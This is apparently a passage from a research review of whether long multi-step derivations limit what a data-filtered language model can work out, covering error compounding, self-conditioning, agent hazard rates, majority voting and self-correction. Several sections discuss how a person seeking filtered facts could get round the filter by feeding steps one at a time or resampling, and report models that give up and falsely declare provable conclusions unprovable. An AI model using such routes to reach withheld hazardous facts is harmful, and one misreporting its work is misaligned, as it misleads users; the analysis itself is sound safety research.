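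The models did not answer "True" to everything. When the team kept the chain at four rules and added irrelevant ones, the accuracy of two of the seven models fell to 80 percent or a little higher at 128 irrelevant rules, and another's fell to 90 percent at 32, so the answers depended on the rules to some extent. But the perfect scores cannot support an estimate of ε, because the test had no false conclusions and a model could therefore score perfectly without following all 128 steps, by answering "True" whenever the rules were listed tidily.

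If a model scores 70 percent at 128 steps and its mistakes come from the chain, its error rate is at least 0.28 percent per step. The real rate is higher if some of its "True" answers were lucky. A rate of 0.28 percent isn't especially low, and a chain of 128 steps looks long mainly because each step is so small.

### How much work a step contains

The alliance task is at the other extreme. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and the model must have all 45 relations right after every update, so each step involves far more than one application of "if A then B". Dividing Claude's error rate per step by the number of values it has to keep right gives a rough comparison between the tasks.

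| Task | Values to keep right | Error per step | Error per value per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 7 | 1.3% | 0.19% |
| Grid | 9 | 7.1% | 0.82% |
| Alliances | 45 | 13.7% | 0.33% |

Claude's error rate per step is about ten times as high on the alliances as on the variables. Per value, it is less than twice as high, and the grid's error rate is higher than both. The per-value calculation is crude because most pairs do not change in a given update, one missed alliance can make many pairs wrong at once, and the underlying fits are loose. But it makes the collapse in accuracy after five steps much easier to explain. Five updates of a ten-agent network involve about 225 relations, and a model that gets each one right 99.67 percent of the time will get them all right in about half its attempts.

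Chapra and colleagues instead think the alliances expose a limit of the transformer architecture. They argue that the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, reads everything as one flat sequence and has no natural way to keep each agent's relations separate. But one of their own trials suggests that the layout of the state matters at least as much. At 15 updates, Claude solved none of 20 problems with the ordinary prompt, but solved four when the prompt gave every agent a labelled slot. Labels should not overcome a permanent architectural limit, though four successes are too few to rule one out.

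The same difficulty of counting affects the logic problems of Al-Negheimish and colleagues, which come from a benchmark called ProloNg. A rule in one of them might state that an employee may use a system if the employee has approval and has completed training, and approval may in turn depend on two further conditions. The model must decide whether a given conclusion follows. In half of the problems it does not, because the team changed one of the necessary facts, so guessing scores 50 percent. Most of the eight models were near chance beyond depth 10. The best one, GPT-5.5, stayed accurate up to depth 16 and scored 67 percent at depth 20. (An earlier abstract of the work, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, had reported that every model fell to chance.)

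The proofs branch heavily, although the paper describes them as simple chains. A typical problem at depth 10 has 95 rules and a proof that passes through about 230 conditions. At depth 20 there are 1,820 rules and 4,255 conditions, so doubling the depth multiplies the number of conditions by nearly 19. Every condition has to hold, so n is in the hundreds or thousands, and the collapse in accuracy that seemed to come after ten steps actually comes after a couple of hundred.

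Scientific derivations also differ in how much information each line depends on. When deriving the pendulum's period, each line depends only on the equation above it and perhaps one definition. A derivation with a dozen coupled quantities, where changing one alters all the others, would be more like the alliance task, even if it were just as short.

### Steps that models leave out

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ assumes that a model attempts every step, but in several of these experiments it did not. In ProloNg, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. At depth 22, the typical proof passes through 5,604 conditions, which leaves fewer than four tokens for each, too few to write out the whole proof.

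The models instead declared the conclusion unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this for 97 of the 100 provable conclusions, claiming that support was missing when it was in the prompt. It also rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable conclusions, which counts as correct, but it identified the missing fact in only 11 percent of those cases. GPT-5.5 identified the missing fact in 34 of its 84 correct rejections. Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the models as effectively giving up when the proof gets too long, and the token counts support this.

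Panda and colleagues saw the same tendency in arithmetic. As the procedures got longer, models more often wrote out fewer steps than the prompt had listed. Between 5 and 95 steps, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and the share of replies with a readable final answer fell by about 25. Replies without a readable answer could therefore account for more than half of the lost accuracy, although some of them would have been wrong anyway.

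To test whether more careful working would help on the alliance task, Chapra and colleagues told Claude to restate all of the agents' beliefs after every update. Claude still solved none of the 20 problems, which they took as a sign that prompting cannot fix the failure. But its replies grew only from about 1,280 tokens to 1,360. Spread over 15 updates, 1,360 tokens is roughly 90 per update, too few to list 45 pairs one by one. Claude seems to have largely ignored the instruction, so the trial provides little evidence about what would have happened if Claude had followed it.

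Omitted work and accidental slips need different remedies. Lowering ε requires a better model, but a user can get every step attempted by writing a short program that gives the model one step at a time. Researchers have got language models to complete a million steps correctly by splitting up the work this way and voting on each step. Ordinary software can also carry out the steps. On one of Yiu's tests, models with tools scored 76 to 94 percent, while similar models reasoning in text alone scored 17 to 42 percent. A standard Prolog interpreter solves the largest ProloNg problem in about half a second.

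### Depth and context length

Problems that need more inferences usually also have longer prompts and longer working, so accuracy could fall because of the amount of text instead of the number of inferences. In the original ProloNg problems, the two have a correlation of 0.97. A first statistical analysis attributed nearly all of the decline to context length, but the correlation is too strong for that split to be reliable.

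Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore built a second set from 50 programs of depth 10. They asked about conclusions at different depths within each program, so that the prompt stayed the same length while the proof grew. They tested four open-weight models on this set.

| Depth | Accuracy with a prompt that grows with depth | Accuracy with a prompt of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% (133 tokens) | 86% |
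| 4 | 98% (351 tokens) | 77% |
| 8 | 84% (1,329 tokens) | 75% |
| 10 | 70% (2,543 tokens) | 68% |

Prompt length and depth both reduce accuracy. At depth 0, where a model only has to find one stated fact, the longer prompt alone lowered accuracy by 13 points. With the prompt held constant, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered it by another 17. Oddly, reasoning models failed one time in seven to find a fact in a few pages of text. Some of those failures may be explained by the inclusion of Qwen3.5 models, which often ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

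If a model reads less accurately as its own working piles up, then ε grows along the chain instead of staying constant, and long derivations are even harder than the formula predicts. Such an effect would also make the problem easier to treat. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model reasons reliably in short contexts and poorly in long ones. It proposes having the model replace its working at regular intervals with a compact summary, chosen so that the model would continue from it much as it would from the full text. This does not require changing the model's parameters. The approach looks promising for derivations whose later steps need only a few earlier results.

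The amount of state to track, along with the answer that was always "True", explains much of why models did so well on 128 rules and so badly on five alliances. Context length doesn't explain the contrast, because the prompts with 128 rules are longer, and neither does model strength, because the weaker models did better. *seqBench* (2025) allows cleaner tests of such explanations. In its problems an agent moves through an environment, and the designers can separately vary the number of actions, the number of times the agent has to go back (to fetch a key for a locked door, for example) and the share of irrelevant facts. Even the best models of 2025 failed systematically on problems that needed very little search.

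### When every step is easy on its own

Several benchmarks deliberately use steps that models can already do. *LongCoT*, released in April 2026, contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. The questions are short, but solving one takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning through a network of interdependent steps. At release, the best model, GPT 5.2, solved 9.8 percent and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1 percent. *LongCoT* states that leading models can handle each step individually, so the failures reflect a limit on long reasoning. Both models are now about a year old, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores reflect the state of models in late 2025 more than current ability.

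If a model can do every step of a derivation when given each one separately, but fails on the whole derivation, it isn't failing for lack of a fact or a technique. This matters a good deal for a filtered model, because it means the model has all the general science the derivation needs.

Showing that the steps are easy enough is much harder. If a model makes no mistakes in 100 tests of one kind of step, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a chain of 200 steps would succeed about once in 440 attempts. It would succeed 82 percent of the time if the error rate were 0.1 percent, which is also consistent with a perfect score on the 100 tests. By the same arithmetic, a model that solves 9.8 percent of problems with 100 steps each could be getting 97.7 percent of the steps right. Most people would call such steps easy,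 so the low score doesn't by itself show a special weakness in long reasoning.

To test whether a model has a weakness beyond ordinary compounding of errors, one has to measure its step accuracy precisely, multiply it across the steps, and compare the product with its accuracy on whole problems. A whole-problem accuracy well below the product would suggest such a weakness. The model might be losing track of the state, misreading a long context, skipping steps, or making more errors because its earlier errors are in the context, an effect called self-conditioning.

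LongCoT also leaves the choice of steps to the model, and planning is one of the abilities it is designed to test. Low scores on it therefore combine errors in choosing steps with errors in carrying them out, while Panda and colleagues measured only errors in carrying them out.

Training can also improve how well a model handles a long chain without teaching it any new kind of step. *R-Horizon* linked existing problems so that each depended on the one before, and found that even the most advanced reasoning models did considerably worse on these chains. It then trained a model on such chains, rewarding correct answers. The model improved on them, so some of the weakness came from a lack of practice. The model also gained 7.5 points on ordinary problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

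A developer might find that a filtered model can do each step of a harmless derivation but not the whole derivation, and take this as evidence that the model couldn't work out the filtered facts if deriving them took many steps. The length of the derivation would protect those facts from someone who asks a single question, but much less from someone who already knows the steps and gives them to the model one at a time.

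## Whether errors are constant and independent

Premise 4 of the argument from long derivations is that every step has the same chance of error, whatever came before it. This could be false because the error rate changes along the chain, because one error makes the next more likely, or because a model makes the same error every time it attempts the derivation. Some of these departures make a long derivation harder than the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ predicts, and others make it easier.

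### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether a model can carry out steps it is given. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. Because the dictionary supplies the knowledge the model needs and the sequence of words supplies the plan, a wrong total means the model failed to carry out a step.

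The team tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without written working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50 percent likely to still be right after 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5 percent per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

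The models remained almost perfect over long conversations when they had to do only one part of the step, either looking up numbers or adding two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and it fell further when they also had to look up the numbers. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

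### Wrong answers in the history

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because the model sees its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was right, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. This decline was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

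Accuracy fell further when Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the history, and the more they inserted, the more it fell. They call this self-conditioning. It occurred even in the largest models without reasoning training. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

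Choosing the errors artificially makes this much stronger evidence than an ordinary record of mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of GPT-4 editing computer code, where 90.5 percent of edits eventually succeeded overall but only 57.2 percent did after a failed edit. Some of that gap must arise because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place. Difficulty could also explain some of the result in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), which found that in most of its tasks, models were less accurate when more of their earlier output was wrong. Models writing code were less sensitive to past mistakes.

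Self-conditioning does not change the chance that all n steps are right, which depends only on how often the model errs after a correct history. Once the model makes its first error, the chain has already failed. Suppose a model errs on 1 percent of steps while its history is clean and on 10 percent afterwards. It completes 100 steps without error 37 percent of the time. Its average error rate is 4.3 percent, and putting that average into the formula would give a success rate of only 1.2 percent. Self-conditioning therefore makes published step accuracies too pessimistic as a guide to how often a model completes a chain without error. It does harm a model that could otherwise have noticed its first error and recovered.

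The distinction also casts doubt on an explanation in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested ten models on tasks of increasing length. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8 percent of the short tasks. If errors compounded at a constant rate, it would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33 percent, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22 percent. The paper attributes the shortfall to agents persisting in their errors. But persisting in an error cannot lower the chance of completing a task without making one. Persistence could explain the shortfall if errors take a while to ruin a task, because short tasks would often end first. Alternatively, the longer tasks may have been harder per step. The average over all ten models fell less than the same calculation predicts, from 76 percent to 51 rather than 34, although averaging over strong and weak models always makes such a decline shallower.

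The decline from length alone does support the argument, because it raises ε even when every earlier step is right. Sinha and colleagues partly remedied it by showing the model only the most recent turns. This works for a running sum because each new total depends only on the last one. In a derivation that uses line 3 again at line 40, the model would no longer see line 3.

### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

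The Qwen3 reasoning models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps still got worse as the number of earlier errors rose, so writing out steps was not enough to prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers in training may direct a model towards the right result instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the reasoning models may be unaffected because the software deletes their earlier working after each turn, so each new turn starts without it.

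Which of these explanations is correct matters for long derivations. If deletion protects the models, it does so only between turns, so a model that writes a derivation as one long chain of thought would still have all of its earlier mistakes in context.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, came closer to that situation. They gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and then had them solve the problem themselves. On a harder subset of the AIME 2024 problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52 to 18 percent, GPT-5's went from 89 to 88 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99 percent. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5 lost about six points. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on such problems.

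The wrong drafts also changed how the models reasoned. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, so one can compare the structure of different solutions. Solutions written after a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than solutions written from scratch did, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong.

High accuracy on a problem does not always protect a model from the effect of earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without earlier errors in the conversation. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem without earlier errors hardly predicted its accuracy after two wrong answers of its own (a correlation of 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73. Reasoning training thus greatly reduces self-conditioning, and little of it remains in the strongest models tested, but reasoning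 removes it altogether only for the running sum.

Reasoning also lengthened the chains that models could complete in a single reply. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words, each standing for a number, that a model could add up in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that had to answer without any working managed no more than six. If each word counts as one step, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.01 percent per step. Addition is a relatively easy chain, though, because the numbers can be added in any order. These models are also now more than a year old.

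Later tests on different tasks gave mixed results on whether accuracy deteriorates along the way. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write programs for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, though the drop was much smaller when the model worked through a coding tool. A constant error rate would also produce a decline with length. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, accuracy dropped in the later parts of a task, where questions may also depend on more of the earlier work. *Odysseys* (2026) found no such deterioration when Claude Opus 4.6 worked on websites. The model's efficiency score was 1.06 percent with a limit of 100 actions and 1.08 percent with a limit of 200. A web agent can usually go back and try another page, so its mistakes are easier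 to recover from than mistakes in a derivation.

### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing at the next moment, given success so far, stays the same throughout a task. He used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and measured the length of a task by the time a human needs for it. Under this model, an agent that succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of the two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of the four-hour ones.

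If the hazard is constant, the 50 percent horizon also determines the horizons at other success rates. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third as long, the 99 percent horizon about 1/70 as long, and the 99.9 percent horizon about 1/700 as long. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon at 15 minutes and its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data.

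Humans fitted less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and still on more than a fifth of those that took twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4 percent. (Ord's article gives 6.25 percent, which halves the success rate at each doubling of the length instead of squaring it.)

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

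S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^κ).

The shape parameter κ determines how the hazard changes over time. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for a product whose defects mostly show up in the first few days. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. Most models were at about 0.6, and humans were at about 0.37. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a more flexible curve always fits better, but that he was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

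The curves differ little near the 50 percent horizon and a great deal away from it.

| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant hazard succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and an agent with κ = 0.6 succeeds about once in 16. Taken at face value, the falling hazard weakens the argument considerably for derivations beyond a model's horizon. It has the opposite effect on short tasks. With κ = 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50 percent horizon, so an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about three seconds.

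The extremes of these curves are guesses. METR fits its data with a log-logistic curve, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of the 99 percent horizon differ by a factor of 20. He slightly prefers the Weibull on general grounds, but concludes that nobody knows the 99 percent horizon.

### Mixed tasks can imitate a falling hazard

The measured risk of failure per minute can fall with task length even if agents do not become safer as a task goes on. Ord warned of this in a footnote to his first article. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half 10 percent, and that the risk never changes within a task. Then 5.5 percent of one-minute tasks fail. But the success rate on 51-minute tasks is only 1.1 percent lower than on 50-minute tasks, because almost all the successes at that length come from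 the easier kind. Someone who saw only the combined curve would conclude that the risk per minute had dropped to a fifth of its initial value.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this ambiguity affects the curves people have fitted to METR's data. A Weibull curve with κ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task, if tasks differ enough in difficulty. Running the same task more than once could show which of these is happening, but adding more tasks would not.

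Suppose an agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability e^(−Ztᵏ), where Z is the task's difficulty and k describes how the hazard changes within the task. Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2Ztᵏ), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Requiring two successes is therefore equivalent to doubling the task's length if the hazard is constant (k = 1), more than doubling it if the hazard falls, and less than doubling it if the hazard rises. The method uses this relationship to estimate k by comparing how often an agent succeeds in one run with how often it succeeds in both of two runs.

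Zhao cites an analysis that compared the horizon for four successes in a row with the horizon for one. If the hazard were constant, the first should be a quarter of the second. In METR's data it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6 and means the hazard rises. Zhao's own analysis of five leading models in METR's first data release also suggests that the hazard does not fall. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

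The conclusion requires the strong assumptions that difficulty does not depend on length, that runs do not share accidental causes of failure, and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Zhao also acknowledges that the high values may only mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for an AI. Testing this would require varying the length of the same task, as the running-sum experiment does, but METR's data contain each task at only one length.

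Hamilton's curve remains a reasonable forecast for a task picked at random from a collection like METR's, but it is a poor guide to one particular derivation. If mixed difficulty explains the curve, a model that has reached line 40 of a derivation is no less likely to fail at line 41 than it was at line 4. The high success rate on long tasks would come from derivations that were easy throughout, so a developer would need to know whether the filtered fact has such a derivation.

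### Whether a few points decide the outcome

The error rate can also vary along a chain because most of the risk is concentrated in a few places. Arbuzov and colleagues assumed this in their model of key tokens but did not measure it. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models seven tasks, such as multiplying long numbers and counting objects, and increased the number of steps without changing the kind of step. For each wrong answer, they found the first token at which the reasoning went wrong.

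One or two types of error accounted for most failures in each task. In a parity task, where the model tracks whether a count is odd or even through a series of 50 actions, 78.6 percent of errors came from recalling the wrong name. As the chains grew longer, the main types of error became more frequent, while the others hardly changed.

The errors usually occurred where the model was uncertain which token to write. Li and colleagues also found that the right answer was often still present inside the network, and that switching off one attention head (a small component that draws information from earlier tokens) could restore the correct output. When a program chose which heads to switch off and when, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 42 to 49 percent. It rose to 61 percent when the program was also given the exact locations of the errors.

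This is good evidence that tokens differ greatly in risk, but it doesn't show that a long chain has only a few high-risk points. The model has to recall a name at every action, so a parity problem with 50 actions has 50 chances for the same type of error. The probability of success then still falls exponentially with length, as it does when key tokens make up a fixed share of a text. The weakness may also be temporary, since the newer Qwen3-8B scored 98.7 percent on the parity task.

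Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute failures on repetitive tasks to a build-up of small disturbances. In their account, a model attends slightly too much to irrelevant tokens. The effects accumulate harmlessly until their sum crosses a threshold, and then the model writes a wrong token. Because the model uses the same imperfect parameters at every token, the disturbances at different tokens are correlated.

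Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, is the level of noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2 the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Accuracy stays near 100 percent for short tasks, then drops quickly, and then levels off into a slow decline in which doubling the length divides it by four. At half the 50 percent horizon this curve gives 94 percent, where a constant error rate gives 71. At twice the horizon it gives 16 percent instead of 25, and at ten times the horizon 0.7 percent instead of 0.1. A developer who tested a model only on short chains would therefore see almost no errors and overestimate how far the model could go. A developer who extrapolated exponentially from the steep part would underestimate its chances on very long chains.

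Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including list reversal, arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted the results well in nearly every case, while the assumption of independent errors per token fitted them badly. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, perhaps because the model switched methods as the numbers got longer. It fitted well again when the prompt prescribed one method.

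The good fit supports the shape of the curve more than the mechanism. The formula has two free parameters for each model and task, while the exponential has one, and a version that assumes uncorrelated disturbances fits about as well. The tasks also repeat one operation on a small set of symbols, which few scientific derivations do. The benefit of labeling digits is more direct evidence that attention is at fault. Prompted to label each digit with a power of x according to its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

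### Errors that recur in every attempt

Someone looking for a filtered fact can ask a model many times, but how much this helps depends on whether the model's errors are random or systematic. A random error, such as miscopying a minus sign, varies from one attempt to the next, while a systematic error recurs because its cause, such as a false belief about which formula applies, is present every time.

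Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of problems on its first attempt. If every attempt at every problem has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the model will solve about 88 percent of the problems at least once in 20 attempts. If it always solves the same 10 percent and never solves the others, it will still have solved only 10 percent after 20 attempts. A test with one attempt per problem gives the same score in both cases.

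METR's data lie between these extremes. Zhao reports that when an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the results were independent. Repeating a task therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests, though it does help on tasks where results vary.

Taking a majority vote among several answers can remove random errors without knowing the right answer. If each of five attempts has an independent 70 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, voting lowers its accuracy to 32 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which voting added 17.9 points on a set of school mathematics problems. They report that voting does not help when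 the model lacks the necessary knowledge, because every attempt then fails in the same way.

In the running-sum experiment, voting at each turn hardly improved Gemma3 12B. Voting would have removed most independent errors, so this suggests that the model tends to reach the same wrong total whenever it is given the same history. Errors also vary only if the attempts are kept separate. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B improved steadily when they took a vote among independent solutions, but got worse when they had it repeatedly revise its previous solution.

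If errors are random, a model that rarely completes a long derivation may still complete it once in many attempts, which weakens the argument from long derivations. Systematic errors strengthen the argument because they recur across attempts, and filtering the training data is likely to cause some of them. If a derivation depends on an idea that only the filtered texts explained, a thousand attempts may all go wrong at the same line. This kind of protection depends little on the derivation's length. A different model may avoid the error, although models can share one, as three did in a physics project.

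## Whether reasoning models correct their own mistakes

Premise 5 of the argument from long derivations is that the model does not repair its errors. A model that often goes back and fixes wrong lines can succeed at a long derivation even though it will almost certainly make some mistakes along the way.

Self-correction means that a model finds and repairs its own error without outside information. It differs from resampling, in which the model writes an independent solution that can be right even if the model found nothing wrong with the old one. It also differs from repair after feedback, in which the model receives new information, such as a user's reply that the answer is wrong or a crash when it runs a program. Someone trying to derive a filtered fact can seldom tell the model that its answer is wrong, because they don't know the fact.

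### A chain that can recover

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ treats the first error as final. Suppose instead that a correct chain goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and that a wrong chain becomes correct again with probability r at each step. If pₙ is the chance that the chain is correct after n steps, then

pₙ₊₁ = (1 − ε)pₙ + r(1 − pₙ).

Here (1 − ε)pₙ counts the chains that stay correct, and r(1 − pₙ) counts the ones the model has just repaired. Starting from a correct chain, the solution is

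pₙ = r/(r + ε) + [ε/(r + ε)](1 − r − ε)ⁿ.

The term with the exponent n shrinks towards zero as the chain grows, so the chance of being right tends to r/(r + ε) instead of zero. With ε at 2 percent and r at 20 percent, that limit is about 91 percent. The chance gets close to the limit within ten steps and stays there through 200. Without repair, a chain of 200 steps would succeed 1.8 percent of the time. Even an r of 1 percent would raise this to about a third.

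Miranda names a chain of this kind as the alternative to unrecoverable errors and proposes fitting both to real success rates, but reports no results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived the same formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) for a model that answers a question repeatedly, seeing its previous answer each time. In their version, ε is the chance that a new round spoils a right answer, and r is the chance that it fixes a wrong one. They tested eight models on eight sets of questions, and the values of ε and r measured in a single round predicted accuracy over five rounds well. But each round produces a whole new answer, so the good fit doesn't show that the steps of a derivation behave this way.

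Several assumptions make the 91 percent figure optimistic. The formula treats old and new errors as equally likely to be repaired, although an error in line 5 may be much harder to find from line 90. It ignores self-conditioning, which would lower r once the context contains errors. It also assumes that repairing one error corrects the whole chain. In a real derivation, a model that reaches line 45 and then finds a wrong sign in line 5 has to redo every line that depends on that sign.

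AI agents often fail to recover completely from an error. *SecondChance*, a benchmark from November 2026, measures error correction and complete recovery separately. It reports that in one environment, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26 percent of the errors when given a repair plan but completed no recoveries. The best model overall, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16 percent of recoveries unaided and 27 percent with a plan.

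Researchers also rarely measure r itself. They usually report how many wrong chains end in a right answer, which reflects repairs over many steps. If a model repairs 10 percent of its errors within 20 steps, r is only about 0.5 percent per step. With ε at 2 percent, the limit is then 21 percent rather than 91 percent.

### The 2023 result

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62 percent to 36.5 after two reviews. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only slightly on these problems, but on multiple-choice questions about common sense it fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 after one review.

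Earlier studies reported gains because they used the known right answers to decide when a model should stop revising. GPT-4 improved from 95.5 to 97.5 percent under that rule. The rule prevents a model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but using it requires already knowing the right answer.

In the two-state formula, review moves accuracy towards r/(r + ε), where r is the share of wrong answers it fixes and ε is the share of right answers it spoils. Review therefore lowers accuracy that starts above this limit. When GPT-4 is right 95.5 percent of the time, it has about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so a review that spoils 1 percent of the right answers must fix about 21 percent of the wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling.

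Huang and colleagues also compared criticism with resampling. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7 percent of the school problems in one attempt. When several copies of it debated their answers, producing nine responses in total, they solved 83.0 percent. A majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2 percent, so debate had no advantage over sampling the same number of answers independently.

### Errors inserted into a chain of thought

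All of these models predate reasoning models. The company DeepSeek trained its R1 models by rewarding correct answers, and it highlighted "aha moments" in which a model wrote something like "Wait" partway through its working and re-evaluated its approach. Reasoning models are much better than earlier models at finding errors in a written solution. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used five tasks in which a model must locate the first wrong step. GPT-4 found it in 17 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the task, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it in 64 to 92 percent.

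Researchers tested whether reasoning models could recover from errors inserted into their own reasoning. They took correct chains of thought from nine open models, cut each chain at a chosen point, added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and let the same model continue. Most models recovered almost every time. The two strongest stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five wrong steps were inserted, with some of the model's own reasoning between one and the next.

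Expressions of doubt seem to help. Normally, about 15 percent of the sentences in these chains expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, and the share rose sharply right after an inserted error. When another model paraphrased the chain in a more assertive style, the share fell to about 7 percent, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change, even though the paraphrase contained no errors.

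This is the best evidence against premise 5, but the test favoured the models because it used only problems that all of them could solve, and nearly everything before the inserted step was correct. Models do much worse when the misleading part is longer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started the chain with a complete wrong solution written by a weaker model, and accuracy fell steeply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy, but only to about half of what the models achieved from scratch.

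### Whose mistake it appears to be

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't check its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in successful corrections when the error is in the model's reply. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error and 28 percent of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65 percent.

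Models without reasoning training often fail to correct errors in their own replies that they would correct in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 such models. In reasoning models it was small and sometimes negative. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning recovered from 88.9 percent of users' errors on school mathematics and 91.6 percent of errors placed in its own reply.

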